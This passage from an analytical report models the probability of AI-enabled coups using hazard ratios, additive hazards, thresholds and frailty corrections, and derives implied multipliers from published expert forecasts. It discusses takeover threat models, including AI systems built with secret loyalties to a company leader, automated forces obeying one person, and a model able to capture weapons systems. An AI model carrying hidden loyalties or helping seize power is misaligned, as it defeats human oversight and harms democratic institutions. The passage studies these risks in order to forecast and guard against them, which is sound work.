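#### A fault in the time interaction

The decline may also be less steep than the formula implies. Goemans has one record per leader per year, but the formula measures time in days. *Proper Specification of Nonproportional Hazards Corrections in Duration Models* (Jin and Boehmke 2017) shows that this mismatch biases the results. Suppose one usurper falls on day 20 and another survives the year. The model should compare them on day 20, using ln 20 for both, but with yearly records it uses ln 365 for the survivor. The way the data are recorded therefore links removal to low values of the time variable, which makes the danger look more concentrated in the early days than it was.

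Goemans's survival table is consistent with this problem. In autocracies, irregular entrants accumulate about 3.5 times as much hazard in their first year as regular entrants, which matches the formula's multiplier on the last day of that year. If the multiplier fell daily from 850, it would average far more than 3.5 over the year, about 50 if the baseline hazard were flat. The table therefore seems to hold the effect fixed within each year, although in the formula it changes daily.

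Jin and Boehmke examined 43 political science studies. Of the 21 that corrected for a changing ratio, 12 could have contained a mistake of this kind and at least seven did. One was the 2004 study by Chiozza and Goemans, whose approach Goemans followed. It reported that presidents in democracies initially face a higher hazard than autocrats, but that the difference then shrinks. When Jin and Boehmke matched the records to the daily clock, the presidents' hazard started lower and rose over time relative to the autocrats'.

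Zhu's survival analysis partly checks the effect of irregular entry, because it leaves out leaders who lasted less than 180 days. In his model with conditions fixed at entry, leaders installed by coups have 1.77 times the hazard of leaders who entered regularly (interval 1.3 to 2.4). When he lets the economy and the level of political violence vary over time, the ratio is 1.26 (0.9 to 1.8). Tests of both models found no significant departure from proportional hazards. Much of the change in the ratio over a leader's time in office therefore probably happens in the first months, though Zhu's definitions differ somewhat from Goemans's. The extra danger just after a seizure is probably real, but the evidence for the later reversal is much weaker.

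### How researchers test for a constant ratio

*Duration models and proportional hazards in political science* (Box-Steffensmeier and Zorn, 2001) explains that researchers who impose a constant hazard ratio on an effect that changes over time get biased coefficients and weaker significance tests.

Researchers usually check whether the hazard ratio is constant with Schoenfeld residuals, which are the differences between each fallen leader's characteristics and the model's predicted average among everyone still in office at the time. If the ratio is constant, the residuals show no trend over time. If usurpers make up more of the early removals than predicted and fewer of the late ones, the residuals slope downwards. The researcher can then add an interaction with time, as Goemans did, or split the data into periods and estimate a ratio for each.

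The effects of conflict on forcible removal mostly pass this check. Chiozza and Goemans tested whether the effect of losing a war changes with time in office and found no sign that it does, with p-values of 0.42 for a linear change and 0.62 for a logarithmic one. They ran both tests on nine conflict variables, for all leaders together and for each of four regime types. Only one of the 90 p-values fell below 0.05, for defeat in a crisis under a mixed regime. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce four or five such results, so this one is little evidence that the effect changes over time.

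These results only weakly support a constant ratio, because few leaders lose wars and a test with few cases can miss a large change. The epidemiologist Hernán has argued with Mats Stensrud that tests for proportional hazards are pointless and researchers should abandon them. Jin and Boehmke repeat Luke Keele's warning that a test can also wrongly reject a constant ratio if researchers leave out a variable or misjudge the shape of an effect.

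Chiozza and Goemans measure time since the leader took office, so their result suggests that a lost war multiplies the hazard about equally for new and long-serving leaders. The test doesn't show how quickly the danger fades after the defeat. For AI, the relevant measure is time since machines began to replace people, and no historical test covers it.

### Whether an AI effect would grow or fade

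Jin and Boehmke quote Licht's view that political processes such as learning and institutionalisation probably often violate the proportional-hazards assumption. AI replacement would involve both. Its effect on risk could grow as a government buys more machines, improves their software and retires the officers who know how to operate without them. One successful seizure would also show other plotters how to do it. But courts and legislatures could learn too, and might acquire their own AI systems, insist on divided command or close the loophole the first plotter used.

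For self-coups in democracies, the multiplier seems more likely to grow than to fade over the next decade, because replacement is at an early stage and a government can buy equipment faster than a legislature can write and enforce rules for it. The multiplier could more plausibly fade later, if safeguards catch up. A forecaster who expects safeguards to be in place before the machines are should use a small multiplier throughout.

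For an officers' coup against an autocrat, the replacement of soldiers might first raise the risk and then lower it, because officers have a reason to act before they lose their troops. Suppose the multiplier is 3 during a three-year transition and 0.5 afterwards. It then averages 1.25 over ten years and 0.88 over twenty. The same assumptions raise a ten-year forecast and lower a twenty-year one, and neither average equals the multiplier in any year.

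### Adding to the baseline instead of multiplying it

A multiplier ties the size of an increase to the old rate. *Standardised survival probabilities*, an article on reporting survival models, points out that a hazard ratio gives no information about the absolute effect. In an additive hazard model, by contrast, a risk factor adds a fixed amount a to the hazard, whatever the baseline:

h(t|x) = h0(t) + ax

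Two adjustments that sound similar can then give very different forecasts. The table compares a multiplier of 5 with an increase of 2 percentage points a year:

| | Baseline of 0.05% a year | Baseline of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard after multiplying by 5 | 0.25% | 25% |
| Hazard after adding 2 points | 2.05% | 7% |
| Rise caused by adding 2 points | 41-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Ten-year probability, no change | 0.5% | 39% |
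| Ten-year probability, multiplied by 5 | 2.5% | 92% |
| Ten-year probability, 2 points added | 19% | 50% |

Adding 2 points and multiplying by 5 give the same result only at a baseline of 0.5% a year, where both give 2.5%. Adding gives the higher estimate below that baseline, and multiplying does above it. Forecasters who agree about fragile states could therefore disagree about rich democracies mostly because some add and others multiply.

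#### When a new route should add to the risk

The choice depends on whether AI removes one obstacle from an existing route to power or opens a route that avoids the old obstacles altogether. Suppose that in the illustrative country somebody is willing to seize power at a rate of 5% a year, or once in 20 years. The plotter has a one-in-ten chance of getting soldiers to obey and, if they do, a one-in-ten chance of getting officials and courts to give way. The hazard of a successful seizure is then

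5% × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05% a year

If machines that always obey replace the soldiers, the first 0.1 becomes 1 and the hazard rises tenfold, to 0.5%. Multiplication is the right form because a plotter must still exist and must still overcome the officials and courts, so whatever makes either less likely in a particular country still lowers the hazard.

Suppose that an AI company's leaders could take power without the army, the civil service or the courts, and that they would succeed at a rate of 0.1% a year. The old obstacles do not affect this route, so its hazard adds to the existing one. In a stable country, the risk would triple from 0.05% to 0.15%. In a fragile country with a baseline of 5%, it would rise only to 5.1%. Applying the stable country's multiplier of 3 there would give 15%.

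Most routes would combine existing risks, which a multiplier can scale, with new ones, which need an added term. A president planning a self-coup with automated forces might not need soldiers but would still need a party, a pretext and compliant judges, so a multiplier fits reasonably well. A takeover by a company has no recorded baseline to multiply, so it needs an added term. A cyberattack that captured a country's automated weapons would also be mostly new, though the risk would depend on how well that country protects its command systems.

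An additive increase should not be the same everywhere either. Only a few countries have companies that build the most capable AI, so adding the risk from the company route to every country's estimate would overstate the risk for most of them. Estimating the added amount requires its own evidence about who could use the route and what would stop them.

When a change makes a ruler safer, as obedient machines might for an autocrat, it is usually better to multiply the hazard by a number between 0 and 1 than to subtract a fixed amount from it. Subtracting can produce a negative hazard, as in Meng and Paine's instrumental estimate for rebel regimes, while multiplying keeps the hazard positive.

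### Partial replacement and thresholds

Under the Cox formula, if full replacement multiplies the hazard by 20, replacing a share x multiplies it by 20^x. Each additional 10 percentage points then multiplies the hazard by 1.35, so going from 80% to 90% adds much more risk than going from 10% to 20%.

Nothing about armies makes this curve likely. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gives an example with a threshold, where 10% of the machines are enough for a coup if the rest do nothing. A plotter with fewer machines has too little force to seize the capital, and machines beyond the threshold hardly matter.

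The threshold could also be very high. If the remaining human soldiers would fight for the constitution, a president with half the army automated might expect a civil war and decide against a coup. The last units to be automated would then matter most, because they are the last that could resist.

The table compares these possibilities. The last column assumes that replacement rises evenly from nothing to 100% over ten years in the illustrative country.

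| Shape of the effect | Multiplier at 10% replaced | At 50% | At 90% | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox formula | 1.3 | 4.5 | 14.8 | 3.1% |
| Straight line from 1 to 20 | 2.9 | 10.5 | 18.1 | 5.1% |
| Threshold at 10% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8.7% |
| Threshold at 90% | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1.4% |

All four rows use the same full multiplier and the same schedule, yet the highest probability is six times the lowest. Raising a constant multiplier from 5 to 20 increases the ten-year probability less than fourfold. The position of a threshold can therefore matter more than whether the multiplier is 5 or 20.

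A researcher can put a threshold into a Cox model by setting x to 0 below it and 1 above it, but the threshold is hard to locate. Singh's work on coordination among officers suggests that it depends on what the rest of the force expects and is ordered to do, so it could differ between two armies with the same number of robots.

The share of jobs replaced is also a poor measure of x. A small guard of armed robots that answers to one person might be able to clear a parliament, which a large fleet of supply and evacuation robots, like most of Ukraine's, could not do. For self-coups, a better measure is the share of usable force near the capital that one person can command without other people's consent. A government could reduce that share by dividing command, even while it kept automating.

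A gradual effect is more plausible for police surveillance and administration, since each additional city with automated monitoring makes it somewhat harder for people to organise. A single integrated database might matter more than a dozen separate ones, though. A forecaster could reasonably use a threshold for the seizure of power and a smooth curve for the repression before or after it.

### Hidden differences between countries

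Countries differ in ways that no dataset records, such as officers' private loyalties or the quality of a secret police force. Goemans's frailty terms, which allow for these differences, have an estimated variance of 0.256 for irregular removal. This implies that a country at the 95th percentile of this unmeasured risk has about six times the hazard of one at the 5th, after accounting for regime type, income and the other measured factors.

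Frailty can make a constant multiplier look as if it fades. Suppose half of a group of regimes are fragile, with a hazard of 5% a year, and half are stable, with a hazard of 0.05%. A risk factor multiplies the hazard of every regime by exactly 5, and a regime leaves the data when it falls. A researcher who cannot tell the fragile from the stable compares all surviving regimes that have the factor with all those that do not:

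| Years since the start | Fragile share of survivors, without the factor | Fragile share of survivors, with it | Apparent multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 44% | 22% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 38% | 8% | 1.1 |
| 15 | 32% | 2% | 0.5 |

The factor removes fragile regimes so quickly that, after ten years, nearly all the surviving regimes with the factor are stable. The comparison group without it still contains a mix of fragile and stable regimes. By year 15 the factor therefore looks protective, though it still makes every regime five times as likely to fall. This could explain part of the decline in Goemans's multiplier for irregular entry, since the weakest usurpers fall first.

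#### Hernán's criticism and the replies

Hernán's 2010 article *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios* made this problem famous. His example was a randomised trial of hormone therapy in which the hazard ratio fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. Hernán argued that the ratio could have fallen because the most susceptible women in the treated group had their heart attacks early, which left a healthier group to compare with the untreated one. The fall therefore doesn't by itself show that the treatment went from harmful to protective. This can happen even in a randomised trial, because randomisation makes the groups alike only at the start.

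The problem also affects a ratio that researchers calculate separately for each period. Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, give an example in which selection moves the ratio from 0.51 in the early period to 1.03 later, making the treatment appear to stop working. According to *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026), this bias does not arise for a factor with no effect, because such a factor does not change who survives.

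Other statisticians think Hernán's conclusion goes too far. *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio* (2023) presents a proof that the ratio involves no selection bias and has a safe causal interpretation. In *How to interpret hazard ratios*, Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026) argue more moderately that the ratio correctly describes how a treatment changes the rate of events among a population's survivors, but does not generally describe how much it changes one person's risk. When the ratio changes over time, a Cox model estimates a weighted average that depends partly on when cases leave the study for reasons other than the event.

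Their distinction settles much of the dispute for a forecaster. The apparent multiplier of 1.1 in year 10 is correct for comparing the surviving regimes, but applying it to a particular country would badly understate the effect there.

The size of the bias depends heavily on how common the event is. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, simulated trials with a hidden risk factor and a constant treatment effect. In an extreme case, the hidden factor raised the hazard 25-fold for half the participants, and 62% of all participants had the event. The estimated hazard ratio for the fourth year fell to about 0.9, although the true ratio was 2. When fewer than 15% had the event, the bias in the logarithm of the yearly ratios never exceeded 18%, even when the hidden factor raised the hazard tenfold. At that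 level of bias, a true ratio of 2 would be estimated as at least 1.77.

Successful coups in rich democracies are far rarer than that, so selection should barely affect a forecast for them. It matters more for the benchmarks, because 22% of leaders in Goemans's data were removed irregularly, and the share of regimes that break down in studies of regimes is larger. His frailty terms should remove some of the bias, because leaders of the same country share a term. Studies of coups by country-year have less of this problem, because a country stays in the data after a coup and can have another.

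#### Using a fragile state's ratio in a stable one

Even a hazard ratio free of selection bias may not apply to every country. A Cox model estimates the multiplier from the events that occur, and most coups occur in fragile states. A frailty term lets the baseline risk differ between countries but still gives them all the same multiplier. Rich democracies contribute many years of data but almost no removals, so a shock could change their leaders' risk of removal by a quite different multiple without noticeably changing the estimate.

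More data would help only slowly. If a shock multiplied the illustrative baseline by 5, researchers would need 2,000 country-years under that shock to expect five successful seizures, equivalent to observing 40 rich democracies for 50 years each.

A fragile state's multiplier could be too low or too high for a stable state. It would be too low if soldiers in the fragile state seldom refuse a coup leader's orders, so that replacing them changes little, while replacing soldiers in the stable state removes a major obstacle. It would be too high if courts, a free press and independent regional governments could stop a president in the stable state whatever the army did.

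 The forecaster therefore has to judge which obstacles exist in the particular country and which of them depend on people whom AI would replace.

### Separate hazards for each way of losing power

A combined multiplier can also fail because it mixes events that respond differently to the same factor. When Goemans pooled every way of losing office, leaders of parliamentary democracies had 3.8 times the hazard of autocrats, but for irregular removal alone the ratio was 0.51. Elections account for the difference. A forecaster who used the pooled figure for coups would wrongly conclude that parliamentary leaders face a higher risk than autocrats.

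Separate hazards need a baseline and a multiplier for each event. The results also have to be combined correctly, because a ruler who avoids one danger stays in office longer and so has more time to face the others. Suppose an autocrat faces a hazard of 4% a year from insiders and 1% from an uprising. The probability that an uprising ends his rule within ten years is 7.9%. If AI cuts the insiders' hazard to 1% and leaves the uprising hazard unchanged, that probability rises to 9.1%.

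This calculation assumes that the hazards are independent, and the evidence for that is mixed. Chiozza and Goemans applied two tests to regular and forcible removal. The Hausman test mostly supported independence, but the Small–Hsiao test rejected it in all ten of its versions for rich countries, perhaps partly because those countries have so few forcible removals. They concluded that the results were good enough overall, and noted that the two tests often contradict each other.

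With AI, the hazards of regular departure and of a self-coup are probably not independent. A president who expects to lose the next election has more to gain from a self-coup, so the two hazards can rise together. Automated forces could strengthen this link by giving a losing president a better alternative to leaving office. A forecaster can allow for this by using a higher self-coup hazard in the months around an election the president is likely to lose.

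### Countries that are not at risk

A split-population model divides cases into those that could have the event and those that could not, at least under present conditions. It estimates timing only for the first group. Svolik used this approach to find that recessions affect only the timing of failure in insecure democracies.

*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) used it to forecast coups, revolts and other irregular changes of leader. Its monthly data covered up to 168 countries and 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014. One part of each model used slow-moving features, such as regime type and wealth, to estimate whether a country was at risk. The other part used faster-changing signals, such as protests and conflict within the government, to estimate when a change would come. The forecasts combined seven models on different themes, because a military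 coup and a mass uprising have different causes.

Their forecast of 8 May 2014 put Thailand among the five countries at highest risk over the following months, and the Thai army seized power two weeks later. One success proves little about a method, but separating the two questions is useful for estimating how AI affects risk.

If π is the probability that a country is at risk and λ is its hazard if it is, the probability of an event within T years is

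p = π[1 − exp(−mλT)]

Suppose the illustrative country's 0.05% comes from a 1% chance of being at risk and a 5% annual hazard if it is. The effect of AI then depends on which part it changes:

| Change | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39% |
| Hazard if at risk multiplied by 5 | 0.92% |
| Hazard if at risk multiplied by 20 | 1.0% |
| Chance of being at risk raised from 1% to 5% | 2.0% |
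| Chance of being at risk raised from 1% to 20% | 7.9% |

No multiplier on the timing can raise the probability above 1%, because the country is secure in the other 99% of cases. The greater danger is that AI makes a secure country insecure. That would happen if the country's security depended on soldiers and officials who refuse illegal orders, and machines replaced them. If its security depended on wealth or a long history of elections, AI might change much less.

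This form suits the question about rich democracies better than a single multiplier does, but its main input, π, is very hard to estimate. A truly secure country and one with a tiny hazard can both go centuries without a breakdown, so the 736 country-years without one among rich democracies in Przeworski and Limongi's data are consistent with either. Historical data also can't be used to estimate how much AI would change π, because every secure democracy in them had human soldiers and officials.

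### The case for keeping the simple multiplier

The alternatives ask for more information than a multiplier does:

| Form | What the forecaster has to supply | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier | A baseline and one ratio | One event in one kind of country over a fixed period |
| Time-varying multiplier | A baseline and a path for the ratio | A transition with a temporary danger |
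| Additive hazard | A baseline and the yearly rate of the new route | Seizures that avoid the old obstacles |
| Separate hazards | A baseline and a ratio for each event | Rulers whose risks move in opposite directions |
| Split population | The chance of being at risk, the hazard if so, and the effect of AI on each | Countries that may be secure |

For AI, nearly all these inputs would be guesses. A model with six guesses can look more rigorous than a model with two without being more accurate, and critics have a harder time finding the guess that affects the result most. A single multiplier can also be compared with the estimates for lost wars and recessions, whereas nobody has published estimates for comparable events in the other forms.

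The simple form is also less restrictive than it looks. For a constant baseline λ and a multiplier m(t) that changes over time, the probability over T years is

p = 1 − exp(−λ × the sum of m(t) over the period)

Only the total matters, so a forecaster can replace any path with its average and get the same answer for that period. In any one country, adding a to a baseline of λ is the same as multiplying the baseline by 1 + a/λ. For example, adding 2 percentage points to a baseline of 0.05% multiplies it by 41. The forms give different results when a forecaster applies the same increase or multiplier to another country, period or degree of replacement.

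Uncertainty about the size of an effect is often as large as the error from using the wrong form. Even if the hazard ratio is constant, the interval for military defeat runs from 4.2 to 15.8, nearly a factor of four. The tests for forcible removal give no strong reason to reject a constant ratio, and frailty causes little bias when events are rare.

This defence works for events with a recorded baseline and a known level of replacement. It does not cover thresholds, which can change a forecast sixfold, or routes to power with no history. A forecaster can account for thresholds by averaging the multiplier over an explicit schedule of replacement, and for new routes by adding a separate term. For example, an average multiplier of 5 on the illustrative baseline of 0.05% a year, plus an assumed 0.1% a year for new routes, gives 0.35% a year, or 3.4% over ten years. Critics can then dispute the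 5 and the 0.1% separately.

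## What range of multipliers can be defended

People who forecast AI-enabled coups mostly give a probability and leave the multiplier unstated. To compare their forecasts with the effects of lost wars or recessions, a reader has to choose a window and a baseline and work backwards. Solving p = 1 − exp(−mλT) for m gives

m = −ln(1 − p)/(λT)

### Davidson's 10%

In an August 2025 interview with AXRP, Tom Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". He built it up from a series of conditions rather than from the rate of past coups. He considers the first three fairly likely: very few companies will develop superintelligent AI, the government could take control of it if it tried, and company leaders will want somewhat more power than they have. He thought two further steps were less likely and suggested 40% for each. A leader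 would have to do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into an AI system, before anyone had put checks in place, and the plan would then have to work technically.

Two steps at 40% multiply to 16%, so the "fairly likely" conditions must lower the figure to 10%. Davidson also wondered whether the 10% should be higher, because a president and a company are separate routes and their risks add up.

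He gave no time limit. If the 10% covers ten years, the implied multipliers are about 11, 21 and 105, depending on the baseline:

| Window for the 10% | Implied hazard | Baseline 0.1% a year | Baseline 0.05% | Baseline 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.05% a year | 11 | 21 | 105 |
| 25 years | 0.42% a year | 4.2 | 8.4 | 42 |

Within each row the forecast is the same, and the multiplier changes tenfold only because the baseline does. With Treisman's highest estimate for the United States, a 0.6% annual chance of losing Freedom House's "free" rating, the ten-year multiplier would be only 1.8, though that event is much broader than a coup. It is therefore more useful to argue about the annual hazard of 1.05% than about the multiplier of 21. Anyone who accepts Davidson's number over ten years has to believe that the United States' annual risk of a successful coup would become about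 half the worldwide average since 1950.

Some of the 10% also belongs to the company route, which has no historical baseline and should be added to a forecast as a separate hazard. If half of the 10% belongs to that route, the remaining 5% implies a multiplier of about 10 for a self-coup on the 0.05% baseline.

### Other stated probabilities

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a larger group, a panel of AI experts, how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040 according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If that happens, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight become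 authoritarian and a 5% chance that the total reaches five or more.

If each of the eight countries has the same independent probability of becoming authoritarian, a 25% chance that at least two do implies a probability of about 12% for each. That probability also gives a 6% chance that at least three do, close to the experts' 5%. For one country, 12% over 14 years is a hazard of 0.91% a year, or a multiplier of 18 on the 0.05% baseline.

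The independence assumption is doubtful because the same technology would reach all eight countries. But the two stated probabilities are enough to calculate a minimum multiplier without it. If there is a 20% chance that exactly two countries fall and a 5% chance that at least three do, the expected number is at least 0.55. That is an average risk of at least 6.9% per country, which gives a minimum multiplier of about 10.

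The two forecasts differ in important ways, so the experts' figure supports Davidson less than it appears to. The experts were assuming rapid progress, whereas his forecast allows for the chance that progress is slow. Without that assumption, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states to stay about the same. The eight countries include India, for which 0.05% is too low a baseline and which may account for much of the expected number. The event also covers every route to authoritarian rule. However, a country must fall to "authoritarian", the lowest of the index's four classes, which is below the "hybrid" class that has long included Turkey.

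In the same survey, the median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of the world's population by 2050 at 1% with slow AI progress and 5% with rapid progress, a ratio of 5. For 2030, the figures are 0.08% and 1%, a ratio of more than 12. These ratios compare two speeds of AI progress and concern mass death, so neither is a multiplier for coups. They show how much a ratio can depend on the time window, even when the same people supply both numbers.

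MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 AI experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. They ranked the centralisation of power among the five with the most severe expected harm. These figures can't be turned into a meaningful multiplier, because power can become dangerously concentrated without a coup, and the survey covers catastrophes anywhere in the world while the 0.05% baseline is for one country. Dividing 10% over five years, or about 2.1% a year, by that baseline would give a multiplier of 42.

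A more specific debate concerns Claude Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. A model that finds and exploits software flaws reduces the number of people a plotter needs to disrupt a country's infrastructure or capture its automated weapons. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access so that they could repair their systems, which helps defenders but also lets one company decide whom to protect. These arguments suggest a higher risk along one route, but they don't show how much higher. The expert panel answered after Mythos was known, so a forecaster who starts from the panel's 25% should not raise it again because of that model.

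All these figures come from people who chose to think about AI risk, which could bias the estimates upwards. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* objected that the respondents were heavily selected for shared views and that widely read memos had promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority. A reply accepted that the event focused on existential risk but doubted that the memos had influenced people so strongly. A multiplier calculated from these probabilities reflects what informed people believe and adds no independent evidence.

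### The largest ratios in research on instability

A few published ratios are well above 20. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, compared 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003 with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years. Instability covered civil wars, mass killings by governments and "adverse regime changes", which were mostly sharp moves from democracy towards autocracy but also included state collapse and radical revolution. The model used four factors, measured two years before the outbreak: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states and official discrimination against minorities.

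The most dangerous type of regime was a partial democracy with factionalism, meaning a country with competitive but flawed elections and polarised blocs that refuse to compromise. Its odds of instability were 37 times those of a full autocracy (95% interval 13.5 to 101), and its odds of an adverse regime change were 157 times as high (21 to 1,164).

The 157 is a poor precedent for a large AI multiplier. An adverse regime change usually means a fall of at least six points on the 21-point Polity scale. Full autocracies are near the bottom already, so most of them cannot fall that far, and comparing anything with them produces a very high ratio. The published coefficients allow fairer comparisons:

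| Factional partial democracy compared with | Odds ratio, any instability | Odds ratio, adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | 37 | 157 |
| Full democracy | 14 | 45 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 5.9 | 12 |

The bottom row comes closest to estimating the effect of one political change in an otherwise similar country, and it gives 12. Even that figure is imprecise, because it is based on only 49 adverse regime changes.

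These are odds ratios, but instability began in only 1.9% of country-years, so they are close to ratios of rates. They are probably somewhat inflated, because Goldstone and colleagues used only countries that had been stable for at least seven years as comparison cases, which leaves out borderline ones. The political scientist James Vreeland had objected that the coding of factionalism partly reflects low-level violence, which would make factionalism an early symptom of instability. Adding separate measures of protest and violence barely changed the results, so this objection does not account for the ratio. But factional partial democracies are already at risk, and the ratio does not measure what any single shock would do to a secure state.

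A test on later data gives a more useful benchmark. The model ranked countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data. Outbreaks followed in 18 of the 251 country-years in the top fifth (7.2%) and in 3 of the other 995 (0.3%), a ratio of 24. Even this ratio may overstate the model's predictive power. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in those years and was relatively poor afterward, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

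A multiplier of 20 would therefore mean that AI replacement alone raises a country's risk by nearly as much as the gap this model found between the most fragile fifth of countries and the rest.

### The case for a small multiplier

Past shocks suggest a small multiplier. A lost war multiplied the hazard of a leader's irregular removal by about 8 in the first year. If that effect fades at the published rate, the average multiplier over a decade is only 2.3. A severe recession multiplied the risk of a coup or democratic breakdown by 1.3 to 2.5 for a year. The collapse of Soviet backing in Eastern Europe had a much larger effect, but it was a single episode.

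All those shocks left rulers and plotters dependent on people. If AI removed that dependence, the effects of past shocks would not limit how large the multiplier could be, but that is no reason to choose 50 over 5.

Replacement will also be partial for years. Davidson told AXRP that it is a simplification to imagine robot soldiers replacing human ones one for one. He expects hundreds of specialised systems to control different equipment, with military contractors reviewing the designs and security staff already looking for foreign sabotage. A company that wanted secret control would have to hide its work from them, and someone might test a stored copy of its AI years later and discover its secret loyalty. These obstacles matter much less to a president, who can openly demand obedient systems. A plotter does not need the whole army, so partial replacement lowers the multiplier only if the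 automated part is too weak or too divided to seize the capital.

Safeguards could improve as the danger becomes clearer. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that almost everyone has an interest in preventing a seizure of power, including most of the powerful, who could lose out to a rival. Davidson suggests letting one company's AI control a military robot while another company's AI can shut the robot down. A secret loyalty in one system would then not be enough to seize power. But 80,000 Hours warns that leaders who want more power may remove safeguards in their way, and that progress may be too fast for institutions to adapt. Safeguards that a president can cancel by order should barely lower the multiplier for a self-coup.

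### The case for a large multiplier

The best argument for a large multiplier is that AI could remove the protections that keep the baseline low. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, democracies prevent coups through legitimacy, professional norms and the many people who can veto an illegal act. Each of these protections depends on whoever seizes the state needing many people to cooperate. If AI ended that need, past rates would reflect protections that no longer existed. The largest multipliers could then apply to rich democracies, which have the lowest baselines.

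Nobody has measured how much of the low rate comes from this need, but a rough calculation shows what is at stake. The illustrative baseline of 0.05% a year is a fortieth of the world average for successful coups. If human cooperation explained the whole difference, losing it would multiply the hazard by 40. If it explained half, measured in logarithms, the multiplier would be √40, or 6.3. (Soldiers can refuse in the average country too, so 40 is not a strict maximum.)

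Some of the protection would probably survive automated armies. Courts, regional governments and elections depend on judges, officials and voters, whom robot soldiers would not replace. Wealth and a long democratic history may also mean that few people want to seize power. *Extreme power concentration* contains no forecast, and its author is uncertain about the size of the problem.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different degrees of replacement. Evidence from past shocks is a reasonable guide while people still carry most of the weapons and run most of the offices, but a poor guide once a single person can command enough force to close a parliament without anyone else's consent. Much of the disagreement about the size of the multiplier is therefore about when that will become possible and whether law will prevent it.

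### Three errors that distort a multiplier

#### Multiplying factors that overlap

Forethought describes three ways AI raises coup risk: leaders can replace staff with AI systems loyal to them, AI projects can build secretly loyal systems, and a few people can have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A forecaster might give each a multiplier of 4 and report a combined multiplier of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

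Suppose that 100 people would seize power if nobody refused, and that refusal now stops 95 of them. Five succeed, so a change that only removes refusal can multiply successes by at most 20. If each of three factors alone would let 15 more people succeed, each has a multiplier of 4. Multiplying the three together gives 64, which is above the limit. If ten of those 15 are the same people for all three factors, and the other five are different for each, the factors together add 25 successes. The total rises from 5 to 30, a multiplier of 6.

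Multiplying is right when the factors remove separate obstacles that a plotter has to overcome in turn, such as soldiers and then courts, but not when the factors offer different ways around the same obstacle.

Goldstone and colleagues found such an overlap between income and infant mortality. In their data, the odds of instability were about 7 times as high at a low income as at a high one, and about 7 times as high where infant mortality was high as where it was low. But income had no significant effect when added to the model that already included infant mortality, because both largely measure development. Multiplying the two ratios, which gives roughly 50, would therefore overstate their combined effect.

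#### Counting AI twice

Many forecasters have reason to raise the American baseline before they consider AI. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on the country's move towards autocracy and calls it the most dramatic decline in American history. If a forecaster responds by raising the baseline from 0.05% to 0.5% a year and then applies the multiplier of 21 from Davidson's estimate, the ten-year probability becomes 65%.

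Davidson's 10% estimate already reflected his view of American politics, and he mentioned concern about democratic backsliding in the same interview. With a baseline of 0.5%, his estimate implies a multiplier of 2.1. Applying a multiplier derived from one baseline to a different baseline changes the forecast it came from.

The baseline can also include some of AI's effect in less visible ways, for example if it rose partly because officials use AI to search merged databases or select people for investigation. To avoid counting that effect twice, the forecaster can estimate the risk for the same country and years assuming AI replacement stops at its present level, then use the multiplier only for the effect of further replacement.

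Risk indices can cause the same problem. *AI amplified democratic backsliding*, which scores 27 countries, includes ordinary democracy indicators so that an authoritarian state gets a worse score than a democracy with the same AI capability. Turning such a score into a multiplier and applying it to a baseline for autocracies would count regime type twice.

#### Replacing a spread with its middle

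A forecaster who is unsure about the multiplier should average the probabilities that the possible values produce. Suppose 1, 5 and 100 are equally likely and λT is 0.005, as in the illustrative country over ten years:

| Multiplier | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 39.3% |
| Average of the three probabilities | 14.1% |

Using only the median multiplier, 5, gives a probability of 2.5%, less than a fifth of the correct 14.1%. Using the mean, 35, gives 16%, which is slightly too high because a probability cannot keep rising in proportion to the multiplier. The single multiplier that gives 14.1% is about 30.

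About 93% of that average comes from the value of 100, so the chance assigned to it matters more than anything else in the calculation. With the remaining probability split equally between 1 and 5, the result is:

| Chance that the multiplier is 100 | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|
| One in three | 14.1% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 1.9% |

This also changes how to read Davidson's estimate. Somebody who thinks there is a 75% chance that AI leaves the risk unchanged and a 25% chance that it multiplies the risk by 100 arrives at 10.2%, without believing that the multiplier is 21 in any scenario. Davidson's view probably also places most of the risk in a minority of futures, because he built his number from steps that may or may not happen. Showing that 21 is an unlikely value for the multiplier therefore doesn't refute his estimate.

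### Setting a range for each event

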